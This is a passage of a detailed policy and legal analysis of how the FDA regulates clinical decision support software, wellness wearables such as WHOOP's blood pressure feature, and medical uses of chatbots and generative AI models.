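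The FDA's examples still don't always separate Criterion 3 from Criterion 4. In ten of them, the agency says that a device fails "Criterion 3 or 4". In seven of those, it gives two separable reasons, that the software provides a specific output (Criterion 3) and that it supports an urgent decision (Criterion 4). In the other three, it combines the reasons. For instance, it describes software that times a caesarean section as giving a "specific, time-critical treatment output or directive". A reader could infer from this wording that urgency still counts under Criterion 3. The main text no longer supports that inference, and all ten tools would fail Criterion 3 anyway because their outputs are specific.

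### The free-speech petition

Evans, who teaches law and engineering at the University of Florida, filed a second petition in July 2023 (docket FDA-2023-P-2808), asking the FDA to rescind the guidance. FDAnews' *Petitioner Says FDA's Clinical Decision Software Guidance Violates First Amendment* reports that she filed it on her own behalf, as a citizen and a patient who wants her doctors to be able to use these tools. According to BioWorld, she thought the constitutional issues warranted an investigation led by the commissioner's office.

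*FDA Regulation of Physicians' Professional Speech* (Evans, 2024) argues that restricting the software doctors use to analyse information restricts what they can tell patients, so the FDA must first produce evidence of harm. A doctor's advice to a patient is speech, and doctors increasingly rely on software to analyse the information behind that advice. In a 2018 case about pregnancy clinics, the Supreme Court held that a law controlling such speech must survive at least intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the harm it wants to prevent is real.

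Evans's argument is weakest where it treats regulating software as restricting a doctor's speech. Device law requires a company to meet certain conditions before it sells a program, but it does not tell the doctor what to say. If those conditions restricted her speech, so would FDA review of a new blood test, because she also bases advice on test results. Evans could reply that software that analyses existing records is more like a textbook than a blood test. That comparison fits a program that finds the right guideline better than one that produces its own predictions.

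Evans also makes a statutory argument that does not depend on free speech. In the Act, the clause about images, signals and patterns is an exception that begins with "unless". The FDA made it Criterion 1, giving it the same standing as the three conditions that define exempt software. Evans argues that courts read exceptions narrowly so that they don't defeat the rule. On her reading, the clause covers only software that takes data directly from the device that produced it. Heartbeat intervals already stored in a patient's record would be ordinary medical information.

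Evans finds support in an earlier version of the bill, which the House passed in July 2015. That version referred to software that acquires or analyses an image or signal "through the use of" a diagnostic device or sensor system, whereas the enacted version refers to a signal "from" one. Evans found no record of why the wording changed and considers it a minor edit. The change can also count against her, since Congress replaced words that favoured her reading with a word that could cover stored data.

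Renaming the exception makes no difference by itself, because software has to satisfy the three conditions and avoid the exception either way. Evans's point about Criterion 2 is stronger. The FDA treats images, signals and patterns as something other than medical information, although most doctors would call an ECG trace in a patient's record medical information. The FDA's reading is also hard to reconcile with the exception, which Congress would hardly have needed if such data did not count as medical information. Even under a broader reading of Criterion 2, a program that analyses an ECG trace would still fail Criterion 1.

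Evans overstates how much data the guidance excludes. She cites an estimate that laboratory results make up about 70% of the information in a medical record, and suggests that the FDA's definition excludes most of it. But she also acknowledges that the FDA counted a single laboratory result as medical information in 2022.

### How the FDA responded

The FDA has 180 days to give an initial response to a petition. In June 2023, four months after filing its petition, the coalition wrote to the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf (McCarty, 2023, *FDA, industry coalition still at odds over September 2022 CDS final guidance*). After the 180 days passed without a resolution, Thompson analysed how long the agency usually takes and concluded that the wait could well be very long. Enzyme puts the average wait at nearly three years and warns that few such petitions succeed.

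In December 2024 the FDA restated its position in a list of questions and answers. Medmarc reports that it made one small concession on urgency: software that only retrieves information, such as laboratory results or medical history, can stay outside device law even if the clinician needs it for an urgent decision. The agency had not responded to either petition by then. The January 2026 guidance mentions neither, and the FDA does not appear to have published a formal decision on either since. A refusal would have given the petitioners a decision to challenge in court.

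Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician and then the senior Republican on the Senate health committee, made the same complaints in a letter of 17 April 2024 (Senate HELP Committee, 2024). He wrote that the FDA had ignored Congress and expanded its authority without showing that the tools were likely to cause serious harm. He asked eight questions, including what evidence the agency had on automation bias and how it had considered small practices that build their own tools. The agency does not appear to have published its answers.

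Law firms were also largely critical. Evans reviewed briefings that major firms published after the 2022 guidance and found broad agreement that the guidance departed from the statute. Her article quotes King & Spalding, which concluded that the FDA clearly intended to regulate software that Congress had removed from its jurisdiction. These lawyers know the field well, but they mostly advise companies that would benefit from a wider exemption.

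### The case for a narrow exemption

The FDA also has good arguments based on the statute. Congress excluded software that processes images, signals or patterns from the exemption, required a reviewable basis for the advice, and kept software that meets the class III criteria under regulation. It could have exempted all software whose output a professional sees before acting, which is roughly what the 1989 draft policy did. The limits it chose suggest a compromise that a very broad reading of the exemption would upset.

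Cassidy's letter also supports the FDA's distinction between recommending and directing, although he is one of the agency's critics. It describes the exempt software as software that "supplements and does not direct" a provider's care. The statute does not contain those words, but the FDA uses the same idea to explain why a directive fails Criterion 3. Cassidy and the agency seem to disagree mainly about whether a single answer amounts to a directive.

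Evans points out that the one paper the FDA cites on automation bias, from 2004, concerned critical decision support, not clinical decision support. Later experiments in which people received wrong advice support the agency's concern better than that paper does. However, they do not show that a list of options solves the problem, so they support the FDA's reading of Criterion 4 more than its reading of Criterion 3.

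Wider oversight would also help reveal problems. Karandeep Singh called for it after his team studied Epic's first sepsis model. The critics want the FDA to prove likely harm before it regulates tools that they consider exempt. But companies hold most of the evidence about those tools and have no duty under device law to share it.

Working conditions in hospitals strengthen the argument for caution about deregulation. DocNotes (2026), a health technology blog, accepts that clinicians should understand why software makes a recommendation, but warns that explanations will vary in quality and that clinical work is "fast and crowded". It recommends caution as the tools become more powerful.

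Some developers preferred clear rules to a wider exemption. MedTech Dive reported that Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis software, and Mayo Clinic, which is developing algorithms that analyze ECGs, both found the 2022 guidance helpful. Their products would probably have needed FDA review anyway, so they had less to lose from a narrow exemption than the coalition's unregulated members.

The FDA's position is strongest on urgent decisions, now that it relies on Criterion 4, and on software that interprets signals directly. It is weakest on software that gives a single recommendation. "Give warfarin, because this patient has a prosthetic valve" is a recommendation in ordinary English, and a doctor can check the reason for it. Patient safety may justify regulating some software that gives one answer, but that is a reason to change the statute or use the final-order process.

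### How far January 2026 met the critics

The FDA changed its approach on each of the main points in dispute, though it seldom adopted the critics' reading of the statute.

| Subject | Statute | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Sets no minimum number | Fails Criterion 3 | Still fails, but with enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate |
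| Urgent decision | Not mentioned | Fails Criterion 3 | Fails Criterion 4 |
| Medical information about a patient | Not defined | What professionals normally discuss | Can include other information if accepted sources support its relevance |
| Automation bias | Not mentioned | Used to explain Criterion 3 | Used to explain Criterion 4 |

The critics' clearest gain is on medical information, where the FDA changed its interpretation of the law. For software that gives a single recommendation, the FDA changed only its enforcement policy. The agency still considers software that recommends warfarin for a patient with a prosthetic valve to be a device, but the maker can probably sell it without FDA review.

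Lawyers disagree about how much the guidance changes. FDA Law Blog sees a broader reading of the exemption and a push towards deregulation. It notes that Commissioner Marty Makary presented the changes as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Covington, by contrast, finds no fundamental deregulatory shift. Haynes Boone takes a middle position and expects the guidance to allow new kinds of output, but only for products that meet the FDA's criteria.

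Both descriptions are fair. More software can reach hospitals without review, which is deregulation for the companies that sell it. The legal boundary has moved much less, because most of the change comes from the FDA's use of enforcement discretion.

The FDA made these changes without first asking for public comment, which FDA Law Blog calls unusual because the changes were more than minor. The coalition had made a similar complaint about the 2022 guidance. This time the changes mostly favoured industry, but clinicians and patient groups had no chance to object beforehand.

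In the same month, the FDA withdrew separate 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. That document described how to show that a program's output is linked to the patient's condition, that the program processes its data correctly, and that the results are accurate in the intended patients. Because it covered evidence rather than classification, withdrawing it did not change which software counts as a device. The decision support guidance still refers readers to the international forum's own copy.

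### What a court would do

Under a doctrine named after the 1984 *Chevron* case, courts often accepted a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

*Loper Bright* has a limited effect on this guidance because courts generally didn't give *Chevron* deference to non-binding guidance. The coalition had acknowledged before the decision that courts defer less to guidance than to formal rules. Before *Loper Bright*, the FDA could have turned its reading into a regulation and expected courts to accept it if it was reasonable. A regulation would still bind companies, but a judge would now decide independently whether "recommendations" can include a single recommendation.

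The FDA's changes in interpretation could hurt its case, because courts give more weight to interpretations that an agency adopted early and has held consistently. The agency added urgency to Criterion 3 six years after Congress passed the exemption, then moved it to Criterion 4 just over three years later. Its treatment of signals has been more consistent, and it regulated software that analyzes them long before 2016. A judge might also value the agency's technical knowledge on questions such as whether five heartbeat intervals form a pattern.

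The agency would probably have a stronger legal position if it used the final-order process, because Congress expressly gave the health secretary the power to make those findings. A court would then mainly review the evidence of likely harm and whether the secretary had followed the required steps.

A related case shows that the risk to the FDA is real. In March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule that would have regulated laboratory-developed tests as medical devices. The court relied partly on *Loper Bright* and held that the agency lacked the authority it claimed. The case concerned the limits of the FDA's power over devices, although it did not involve decision support.

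No one seems to have brought a similar lawsuit over the decision support exemption. A company would struggle to challenge the guidance alone, because it is not binding and courts are usually reluctant to hear such a case until the FDA enforces its view. Evans made this point in her petition, Medmarc reports. Once the FDA acts, a company may find it cheaper to seek clearance or change its software than to spend years in court. The 2026 enforcement discretion makes a test case even less likely, because it removes the immediate threat to many of the companies with the best arguments.

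Congress could settle the dispute over single recommendations by adding a few words to section 520(o)(1)(E). Cassidy became chairman of the Senate health committee in January 2025, but neither he nor anyone else in Congress appears to have introduced a bill to do so.

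## Wearables: wellness products or patient monitors

The decision support exemption doesn't cover a fitness band, because the band's customers are not health care professionals and its software analyses signals from a sensor. But monitoring software can also fall outside device rules if it has a general wellness purpose, such as fitness, sleep or stress management. A company can therefore sell athletes a band that estimates blood pressure without FDA review, but it needs review to sell the band to heart patients for monitoring their condition.

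### The exclusion and the policy

Congress and the FDA each made a rule for wellness products. Section 520(o)(1)(B), one of the five exclusions Congress enacted in 2016, covers software "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" that is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Apps that play relaxing music or log workouts fall under this exclusion, so they are not devices.

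The FDA's own policy, first drafted in 2015, is older and also covers hardware. The FDA issued the current version, *General Wellness* (2026), on 6 January. The agency does not intend to examine a low-risk wellness product to decide whether it is a device or, if it is one, whether it meets device requirements. To count as low-risk, a product must not pierce the skin, be implanted, or use technology, such as a laser, that could hurt people unless specific controls are in place.

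The policy also allows some claims about disease. For example, an app may remind people to avoid strong sunlight because doing so may help reduce the risk of skin cancer. That purpose relates to preventing a disease, so the app probably falls outside the statutory exclusion. The FDA states that three other example apps are not devices, but it doesn't say so about this one.

The exclusion covers only software, and a wearable also contains a sensor, so makers of wearables usually rely on the policy, which gives them less legal security. The policy doesn't give buyers any assurance either, because the FDA warns that a product's inclusion under it does not establish that the product is safe or effective.

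### The dispute over WHOOP

In 2025 WHOOP, which makes fitness bands, introduced Blood Pressure Insights. The feature gives users a daily estimate of their systolic and diastolic pressure, the two numbers in a reading such as 120/80. The user first takes measurements with an inflatable cuff. The band then estimates changes using photoplethysmography, shining light into the skin and measuring how much comes back as blood volume changes with each heartbeat.

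FDA staff discussed the blood pressure feature with WHOOP twice in May 2025, then sent the company a warning letter on 14 July (*WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755*, 2025). The agency mainly argued that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so anything that provides one is a device. It added that it had cleared other blood pressure monitors whose labels did not mention those conditions either.

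The FDA also cited this product's design and marketing. The app showed readings on a green, yellow and orange gauge, and WHOOP's website advertised "medical-grade health & performance insights". The agency considered WHOOP's disclaimers ineffective because some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

WHOOP had argued, in the May calls and a letter of 2 June, that it did not intend the feature for diagnosis and that the healthy-lifestyle exclusion covered it. The FDA rejected both arguments in the warning letter. It added that the wellness policy would not cover the feature either, because blood pressure estimates were not low risk. A falsely low estimate could reassure someone who had hypertension. A doctor who then got a high reading might blame it on the patient's nerves and delay treatment.

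The argument about inherent association is too broad. It would also cover heart rate, which doctors use to recognise rhythm disorders, yet companies such as Apple and Garmin had long sold watches with unregulated heart-rate monitors. In *Blood Pressure Rising* (2025), Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger called the letter aggressive and noted that less than a month earlier the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy, had said he wanted all Americans to use wearables. The coloured gauge and the "medical-grade" claim were better evidence for the FDA, because they suggested a medical purpose whether or not measuring blood pressure is inherently medical.

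WHOOP refused to disable its blood pressure feature after an FDA warning, according to Bloomberg Government's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). In January 2026 the FDA dropped its general argument and accepted that a wellness product can report blood pressure. WHOOP then removed labels that described readings as normal or elevated, according to Android Authority's *FDA finally backs down with its blood pressure complaints against this wearable*. It also adjusted the boundaries on the dial, MedTech Dive reports. A spokesperson called the changes "purely visual" in Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*.

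The dispute ended on 17 June 2026 with the FDA's closeout letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026). The agency wrote that it did not intend to enforce device requirements against the modified version of the feature. It based this decision on its wellness policy, not on the statutory exclusion that WHOOP had claimed, and limited it to that version. WHOOP can therefore keep selling the modified feature, but the FDA never agreed that the feature is not a device.

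Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices* says the original version might still fail under the new policy, which seems right given the "medical-grade" claim. But if the changes were only visual, the new version is as likely as the original to give a falsely low estimate. Removing the word "normal" may make that estimate a little less reassuring, although users can still look up what 118/76 means.

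### What the 2026 guidance allows

Under the January guidance, a product that uses a non-invasive sensor may estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation, glucose or similar measurements if its maker intends the results only for wellness. It must also meet six conditions:

- it does not pierce the skin and is not an implant;
- its technology poses no safety risk that calls for specific controls;
- its purpose is not to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease;
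- its purpose is not to replace a device that the FDA has authorised;
- it does not prompt or guide specific clinical action;
- it does not show values that resemble clinical ones unless someone has validated them.

The maker's own testing can be enough to meet the last condition. At an FDA town hall in February 2026, Aneesh Deoras said that the policy had "no specific requirements for validation". The FDA encourages companies to publish their results and may ask for a summary if they don't.

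A product that meets these conditions can show numbers, ranges and trends, and relate them to sleep or exercise. It loses its wellness status if the labelling, advertising or app names a specific disease or diagnostic threshold, offers treatment guidance, or issues an alarm that recommends specific medical action. Claims of clinical accuracy also disqualify it, so a company can't advertise its blood pressure values as clinically accurate, even though it may need evidence that they match clinical ones.

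The general policy lets an exercise app claim that physical activity may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure. Deoras said that products that make this kind of disease-related claim do not perform non-invasive sensing, so a band that estimates blood pressure apparently cannot make the same claim.

The rules on notifications are the most awkward. If a reading falls outside the general wellness range, a wellness product may suggest that seeing a health professional could help. It must not name a condition, call the reading abnormal, state a clinical threshold, or provide ongoing alerts to manage a disease. FDA Law Blog objected that nobody knew what a wellness range was if it differed from a clinical one, and that telling people to see a doctor without saying why would confuse them.

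Deoras partly answered the first objection. A watch can notify its user when her resting heart rate passes 100 beats a minute, the usual threshold for tachycardia, but it can't display that threshold or the word "tachycardia". It can notify her that her heart rate has been high for several days and advise her to check with her doctor if this is unexpected. It can also show a numerical limit that she set herself, or one based on her usual readings. It can't use a colour or sound that marks the result as abnormal.

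These restrictions keep wellness products from looking like diagnostic ones, but they also remove information that would help users. A user told that her heart rate passed a recognised medical threshold has a better reason to call a doctor than one told only that it was "high".

Whether an oxygen saturation sensor is a wellness product depends heavily on its intended users. A sensor for hikers can be one, but Deoras suggested that measuring oxygen in infants might have no general wellness purpose. Parents who buy an infant sensor are probably worried about illness rather than fitness.

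Whether a glucose wearable counts as a general wellness product depends mainly on whether it pierces the skin. In one of the FDA's examples, a wearable estimates glucose to show how food affects the user and is labeled as unsuitable for people with diabetes or pre-diabetes. Its purpose is general wellness, but it is not low risk because its sensor uses microneedles that pierce the skin. This is consistent with the FDA's practice of clearing continuous glucose monitors for wellness uses, according to Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026). An optical sensor with validated values could qualify as a general wellness product. So could software that gives dietary tips based on readings from a separate glucose monitor, since the software doesn't touch the skin.

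### One wrist sensor sold three ways

Suppose a company makes a wristband with an optical sensor that estimates blood pressure, and wants to sell it to three kinds of customer.

Each morning, the band shows runners an estimate beside their sleep and recovery scores. If the company has validated the estimates and avoids medical claims, the band fits the wellness policy. It may even tell a runner that her readings are higher than usual and that a doctor's opinion could help.

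The company changes the app to look for signs of undiagnosed hypertension. The band is now a medical device because its purpose is to find a disease. Removing the blood pressure numbers would not change that. Apple's hypertension notification shows users less about their blood pressure than WHOOP does, giving no reading and only an alert if 30 days of optical data fit a pattern. Apple still needed FDA clearance for it, which it received in September 2025.

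Finally, the company sells the band to clinics and sends the estimates to a dashboard that nurses use to monitor patients with hypertension. Monitoring a disease is also a medical purpose, so the band is again a device. The dashboard may fall outside device law if it only displays the readings. If it uses a continuous stream of readings to rank patients by risk, it is analysing a pattern and fails Criterion 1.

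A runner can show her doctor the wellness app without making it a medical device. Deoras said patients may choose to share this data with their doctors. An export button is probably acceptable, but a button labelled "Send to my cardiologist" would suggest a medical purpose. The company should also be careful if it learns that clinics are using the runners' version to monitor patients, because the protection for makers who know of unplanned uses may not cover a wellness band.

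It is less clear whether the company can offer all three uses in one band. The FDA warns in its guidance that medical claims about any of a product's functions would take the product outside the wellness policy. But Fierce Biotech notes that WHOOP's device also takes electrocardiograms and detects atrial fibrillation, both medical functions, and the FDA still applied the policy to its blood pressure feature. The agency evidently judged that feature separately. A company could probably combine wellness and medical functions in one device, as WHOOP did, if it kept the claims and screens for each function separate.

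### How accurate cuffless readings are

The accuracy and clinical usefulness of cuffless blood pressure devices remain uncertain, according to an American Heart Association scientific statement summarised in *Top Things to Know* (Cohen and Brady, 2025). Movement, posture and sensor position can all affect the readings, yet most validation studies test people who are sitting still, shortly after calibration.

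Calibration can make a poor sensor seem accurate. A band that repeated the user's last cuff reading would do well in a test a few minutes later, but it would miss any change over the next month. The5krunner's *Blood Pressure Watches 2026* (2026), a comparison on a product review site, describes a similar problem with a band made by Aktiia. Its average error was near zero in seated tests. But when patients changed their blood pressure medication, a home cuff recorded an average fall in systolic pressure of about 19.7 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), while the band recorded a fall of about 1.0.

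An average error can also hide large individual errors. If a band reads 15 mmHg too high for one person and 15 too low for another, its average error is zero. Vital Signals, which launched an uncalibrated ring in July 2026, reports an average error of −0.3 mmHg in 451 people. But it commissioned the study, and nobody has independently published the results. Gupta and colleagues compared wrist devices with a 24-hour cuff monitor in 48 people. For one device, the average difference was −10.98 mmHg, with a standard deviation of 12.45. If the differences followed a bell curve, about a third were more than 12 mmHg from that average.

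By 2026, no consumer cuffless blood pressure device had completed validation against all the applicable clinical protocols in diverse groups of patients, according to the review *Wearable Devices in Cardiovascular Care*. The 2025 US hypertension guideline rates these devices "no benefit" for diagnosing or managing high blood pressure until they become more precise and reliable, the5krunner reports.

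Even when the FDA has cleared a wearable, a doctor still needs to look at how the maker tested it. In October 2026, Yesil reported in *FDA Clears First Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Ring* that the FDA had cleared a ring that needs neither a cuff nor manual calibration. A cleared device has had an outside review, which a wellness band has not. But according to the5krunner, the heart association says that clearance does not require a formal clinical validation protocol.

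### Earlier warnings and false reassurance

High blood pressure often causes no symptoms, so a watch that people already wear could find cases that doctors miss. The best evidence on this trade-off concerns Apple's notification. In the validation data, it alerted 41.2% of people with undiagnosed hypertension and did not alert 92.3% of those without it. Cohen and colleagues used national survey data to estimate its accuracy among US adults with no known hypertension. HealthDay's *Apple Watch May Not Identify All Individuals With Undiagnosed Hypertension* reports that 69.1% of those who got an alert would have hypertension, and 79.0% of those who got none would not.

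Those figures imply that about 295 of every 1,000 such adults have hypertension. The watch would alert about 121 of them and miss the other 174. It would also send false alerts to about 54 of the 705 adults without hypertension.

How much an alert changes the probability of hypertension depends on age. For adults under 30, an alert raises it from 14% to 47%, while no alert lowers it only to 10%, according to University of Utah Health (2026). For those aged 60 and over, an alert raises it from 45% to 81%, and without an alert it is still about 34% by the same calculation. The University of Pennsylvania, where Cohen works, warns that not getting an alert could give users false confidence.

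Given these numbers, the alerts seem worthwhile for people who would otherwise never check their blood pressure. Apple tells anyone who gets an alert to take cuff measurements for seven days before talking to a doctor, so a false alarm leads to some worry and a week of measurements. The 174 people whom the watch misses are no worse off unless they skip a check they would otherwise have had because they got no alert. Nobody yet knows how often that happens, and Cohen and Brady list the lack of evidence linking cuffless readings to health outcomes as one of the remaining research gaps.

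The case for showing daily numbers under the wellness policy is weaker. A reading of 118/76 every morning is probably more reassuring than the absence of an alert, and the company doesn't have to publish its error rate or show that its estimates follow real changes in blood pressure. The FDA could recommend that companies test for this without treating every fitness band as a device. Testing would matter most to people who use a wellness band to monitor their hypertension, as some WHOOP customers did. If the band barely registers the effect of a new drug, they may conclude that the drug isn't working.

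## Chatbots and generative models

The maker of a fitness band can keep it classed as a wellness product by choosing what each screen shows. A company that sells a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate new text, has much less control over the output. A chatbot can summarise a patient's chart, list possible diagnoses and tell a doctor how to treat an overdose, even if its maker advertises it only as a general assistant and claims no medical purpose.

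### One product with no fixed purpose

Classifying each function by its maker's intent works well when developers build every function themselves, because the developer of a sepsis alarm, for example, knows its purpose. But the user of a language model can create a new function by typing a question, and the company may never learn of it. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) lists clinical guidance for professionals and laypeople, diagnosis and note-taking among the health uses of language models.

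Aldo Badano, who directs an FDA division that works on imaging, diagnostics and software, told an advisory committee in November 2024 that open-ended inputs and outputs make it hard to define a generative product's intended use, RAPS reported.

The FDA's general position, as quoted by Innolitics, is that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". A foundation model, a general model that other companies build products on, is therefore not a device just because someone could use it for medicine. If a company uses that model to build a tool for adjusting insulin doses, the tool is a device.

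General chatbots are harder to classify because their makers can disclaim medical use while knowing that many people ask about their symptoms. The FDA may treat that knowledge as evidence that the maker intends a medical use. A rule protects makers who know their products are used in unplanned ways, but it covers only products that are already devices. Commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the agency's oversight, according to MedTech Dive.

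A chatbot built for health questions is easier to classify as a medical device than a general-purpose one. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the intended use of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them for care. They also say it lacks safeguards against other uses that are likely on a large scale, and they want the FDA to step in.

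The argument is stronger when it relies on a product's design than on its likely use. If a company trains and tests a product to judge symptoms, that is good evidence of a medical purpose, even if a disclaimer denies it. But people also look up symptoms in search engines and encyclopaedias, which few would call medical devices. Foreseeable use can support a finding of intent, but treating it as sufficient would also classify a lot of ordinary reference material as medical devices.

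### Telling a model to stay within the exemption

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (*npj Digital Medicine*), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether developers could solve this problem by instructing a model to behave like non-device decision support. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 the FDA's criteria for exempt software, then asked for help with simulated clinical cases. Some cases involved preventive care, and others involved emergencies such as an opioid overdose or a severe allergic reaction.

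GPT-4's and Llama 3's responses on preventive care stayed within the criteria for non-device software. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's responses and 52% of Llama 3's contained advice of the kind that would make software a device. Adding examples from the FDA's guidance to the instructions did not reliably prevent this.

These rates measure how often the chatbots' output fell into a legal category, not how often it was dangerous. Much of the emergency advice described what a trained bystander would do anyway, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would have withheld that advice or listed it among several options, where it would be easy to miss. A developer who kept a chatbot inside the exemption could therefore make it less useful in an emergency.

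An earlier version of the study, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024), described the outputs as violating the FDA's requirements. The published abstract omits that claim and concludes that regulation is needed if the models are formally deployed for clinical use. The later wording is more accurate because guidance is not binding and one reply from a general chatbot does not establish what its maker intends.

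Clinicians may use the models this way anyway. *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, an article from Penn LDI at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that health care providers are increasingly adopting language models for clinical decisions.

GPT-4 and Llama 3 are several generations old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current products. Newer models may follow instructions more closely, but they may also be better at recognising an emergency and more likely to help, which would have the opposite effect on the rate.

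Even a small failure rate adds up in a long conversation. If a model stays within the criteria in 99% of its replies, and failures are independent, the chance that it does so in all of 50 replies is 0.99^50, or about 61%. Roughly four in ten such conversations would include at least one device-like answer. In practice, failures are unlikely to be independent, because a frightened or insistent user will keep pressing for the same kind of answer.

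A developer has more reliable controls than instructions to the model. It can use separate software to block urgent questions, restrict the model to a set of approved guidelines, or require every answer to be a list of options. Each control also gives the company some evidence of what it intends the product to do.

### A note-writing assistant

The exemption matters only for software that would otherwise be a device. A program with no medical purpose is not a device even if it fails all four criteria, so the definition of a device has to be applied before the criteria.

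An assistant that records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the clinical note may not be a device if it only writes down what they said, which is clerical work. Innolitics reports that the FDA has acknowledged that documentation tools may not be device functions. Such an assistant makes no recommendations, so it doesn't need an exemption for them.

Now suppose the patient describes a cough and fever, the doctor orders an X-ray, and the draft note says "Assessment: pneumonia". The doctor never mentioned pneumonia, so the assistant has added a diagnosis, and the company needs to consider the four criteria.

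The function easily meets criterion 2, because what a doctor and patient tell each other in a consultation is medical information under almost any interpretation. It fairly clearly fails criterion 3, because a single diagnosis is a specific output, but it might qualify for enforcement discretion if only one diagnosis is clinically appropriate.

Criterion 1 is less certain. When Deoras called a voice recording a signal or pattern, he was discussing software that analysed the voice itself, whereas a note-writing assistant only needs the words. The FDA's definition of a sensor system requires a medical purpose, and recording a conversation to transcribe it doesn't obviously have one. If the assistant also analysed how slowly the patient spoke, the company could no longer make that argument.

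Under Criterion 4, the doctor has an advantage over users of other software because she was in the room. She can compare the draft with her memory, or with a transcript if the company keeps one. This is a good way to catch an invented diagnosis, but it works less well for omissions, since a note that leaves out a drug allergy can look complete to a tired doctor at the end of a clinic. The comparison also doesn't help her assess the diagnosis itself unless the assistant shows which symptoms led to it.

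### A tool that answers from the literature

Some companies sell physicians a tool that searches journals and guidelines and writes answers with citations. A doctor might ask it how to treat a urinary infection in a pregnant patient. Because the tool advises a professional on treatment, it probably has a medical purpose, and whether it counts as a medical device then depends on the exemption.

A chatbot for doctors meets Criterion 1 if it accepts only text, but not if the doctor can upload a photograph of a rash for it to interpret. It meets Criterion 2 if it relies on guidelines and peer-reviewed articles.

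Whether a chatbot meets Criterion 3 can depend on how a doctor words the question. It may list three antibiotics when asked for the options but name one when asked which is best. US law classifies the software's function rather than each reply, so a company can't easily claim that the tool is exempt for some replies and a device for others. The safest design shows the reasonable alternatives however the doctor phrases the question. Urgent questions raise the same difficulty under Criterion 4, because an emergency doctor can use a reference tool while a patient is having a seizure. The company can argue that this isn't the intended use, unless it designs or sells the tool for such emergencies.

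The main dispute is whether citations are enough to satisfy Criterion 4. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on liability for misdiagnosis, argues that generative models fail the criterion because the true basis for an answer is a long series of probability calculations over fragments of words, which no clinician can inspect. A model's explanation of its answer is just more generated text. The article adds that citations can be invented, or can be genuine but fail to support the claim attached to them.

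The point about probabilities is too broad. The FDA asks for a plain-language description of the method and for sources the doctor can review, but it doesn't ask for every calculation to be shown. A doctor who opens the cited guideline and finds the recommendation there has an independent basis for it, largely regardless of how the model found the page.

Citations are a much more serious problem. A doctor can easily catch an invented reference because the link leads nowhere, but she would have to read a real article to find out that it says something slightly different from the tool's answer. If she has to read every source in full, the tool saves her little time, so she will probably check some answers and trust the rest. A company would have a better case under Criterion 4 if it displayed the exact passage beside each claim and had tested how often the passages supported the claims.

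### A general chatbot asked about chest pain

Suppose a 54-year-old man tells a general chatbot that his chest feels tight and asks whether he should go to hospital. The chatbot meets Criterion 2 because his description is medical information, and it meets Criterion 1 unless he uploads an ECG trace from his watch. It fails Criterion 3 because he is a patient, and Criterion 4 because no professional reviews the advice and the decision is urgent.

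The exemption therefore doesn't apply, but the chatbot's status as a device still depends on whether its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. None of the four criteria covers that intent.

| Use | Medical purpose | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note-writing assistant that adds a diagnosis | Likely | Unclear for audio | Pass | Fail | Unclear |
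| Literature tool for physicians | Likely | Pass if text only | Pass | Depends on the format of its answers | Disputed |
| General chatbot, question about chest pain | Disputed | Pass if text only | Pass | Fail | Fail |

A literature tool that shows its sources to a trained physician faces detailed questions about whether it is a medical device, yet a chatbot that advises a frightened man with no medical training may avoid them because its maker has promised less. MedTech Dive quotes Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, who wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. That would probably require a change in the law, since the device definition depends on intent.

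### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA proposed its two-axis scale for generative AI devices in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper dated 18 August 2026. The FDA requested public comment on the paper, which is neither draft nor final guidance.

The FDA's discussion paper concerns software that is already a device. The agency accepts that "some or all" of the generative functions now used in health care may lie outside the focus of its oversight, but it doesn't identify them. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a threshold issue for many developers. A company that wants to know whether its note-writing assistant is a device has to consult the statute and the January guidance.

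Few products are on the device side of that line so far. A spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. Innolitics counts one, a product from UpDoc that talks to patients between visits. The FDA cleared it in December 2025. The two accounts may be compatible, because Innolitics says a language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol does the medical work, and the department may not regard the generative part as the device.

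The first axis measures how independently a function acts, in four steps:

- it gives information without directing anyone, such as a cardiovascular risk score;
- it directs someone towards an action, such as going to an emergency department;
- it takes an action under a clinician's supervision;
- it acts autonomously.

The other axis is how serious a wrong output would be. According to Innolitics, advice to use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether to seek emergency care for chest pain, or on how to adjust a daily insulin dose, ranks high even though the software only provides information. A program that prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat on its own would rank below one that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

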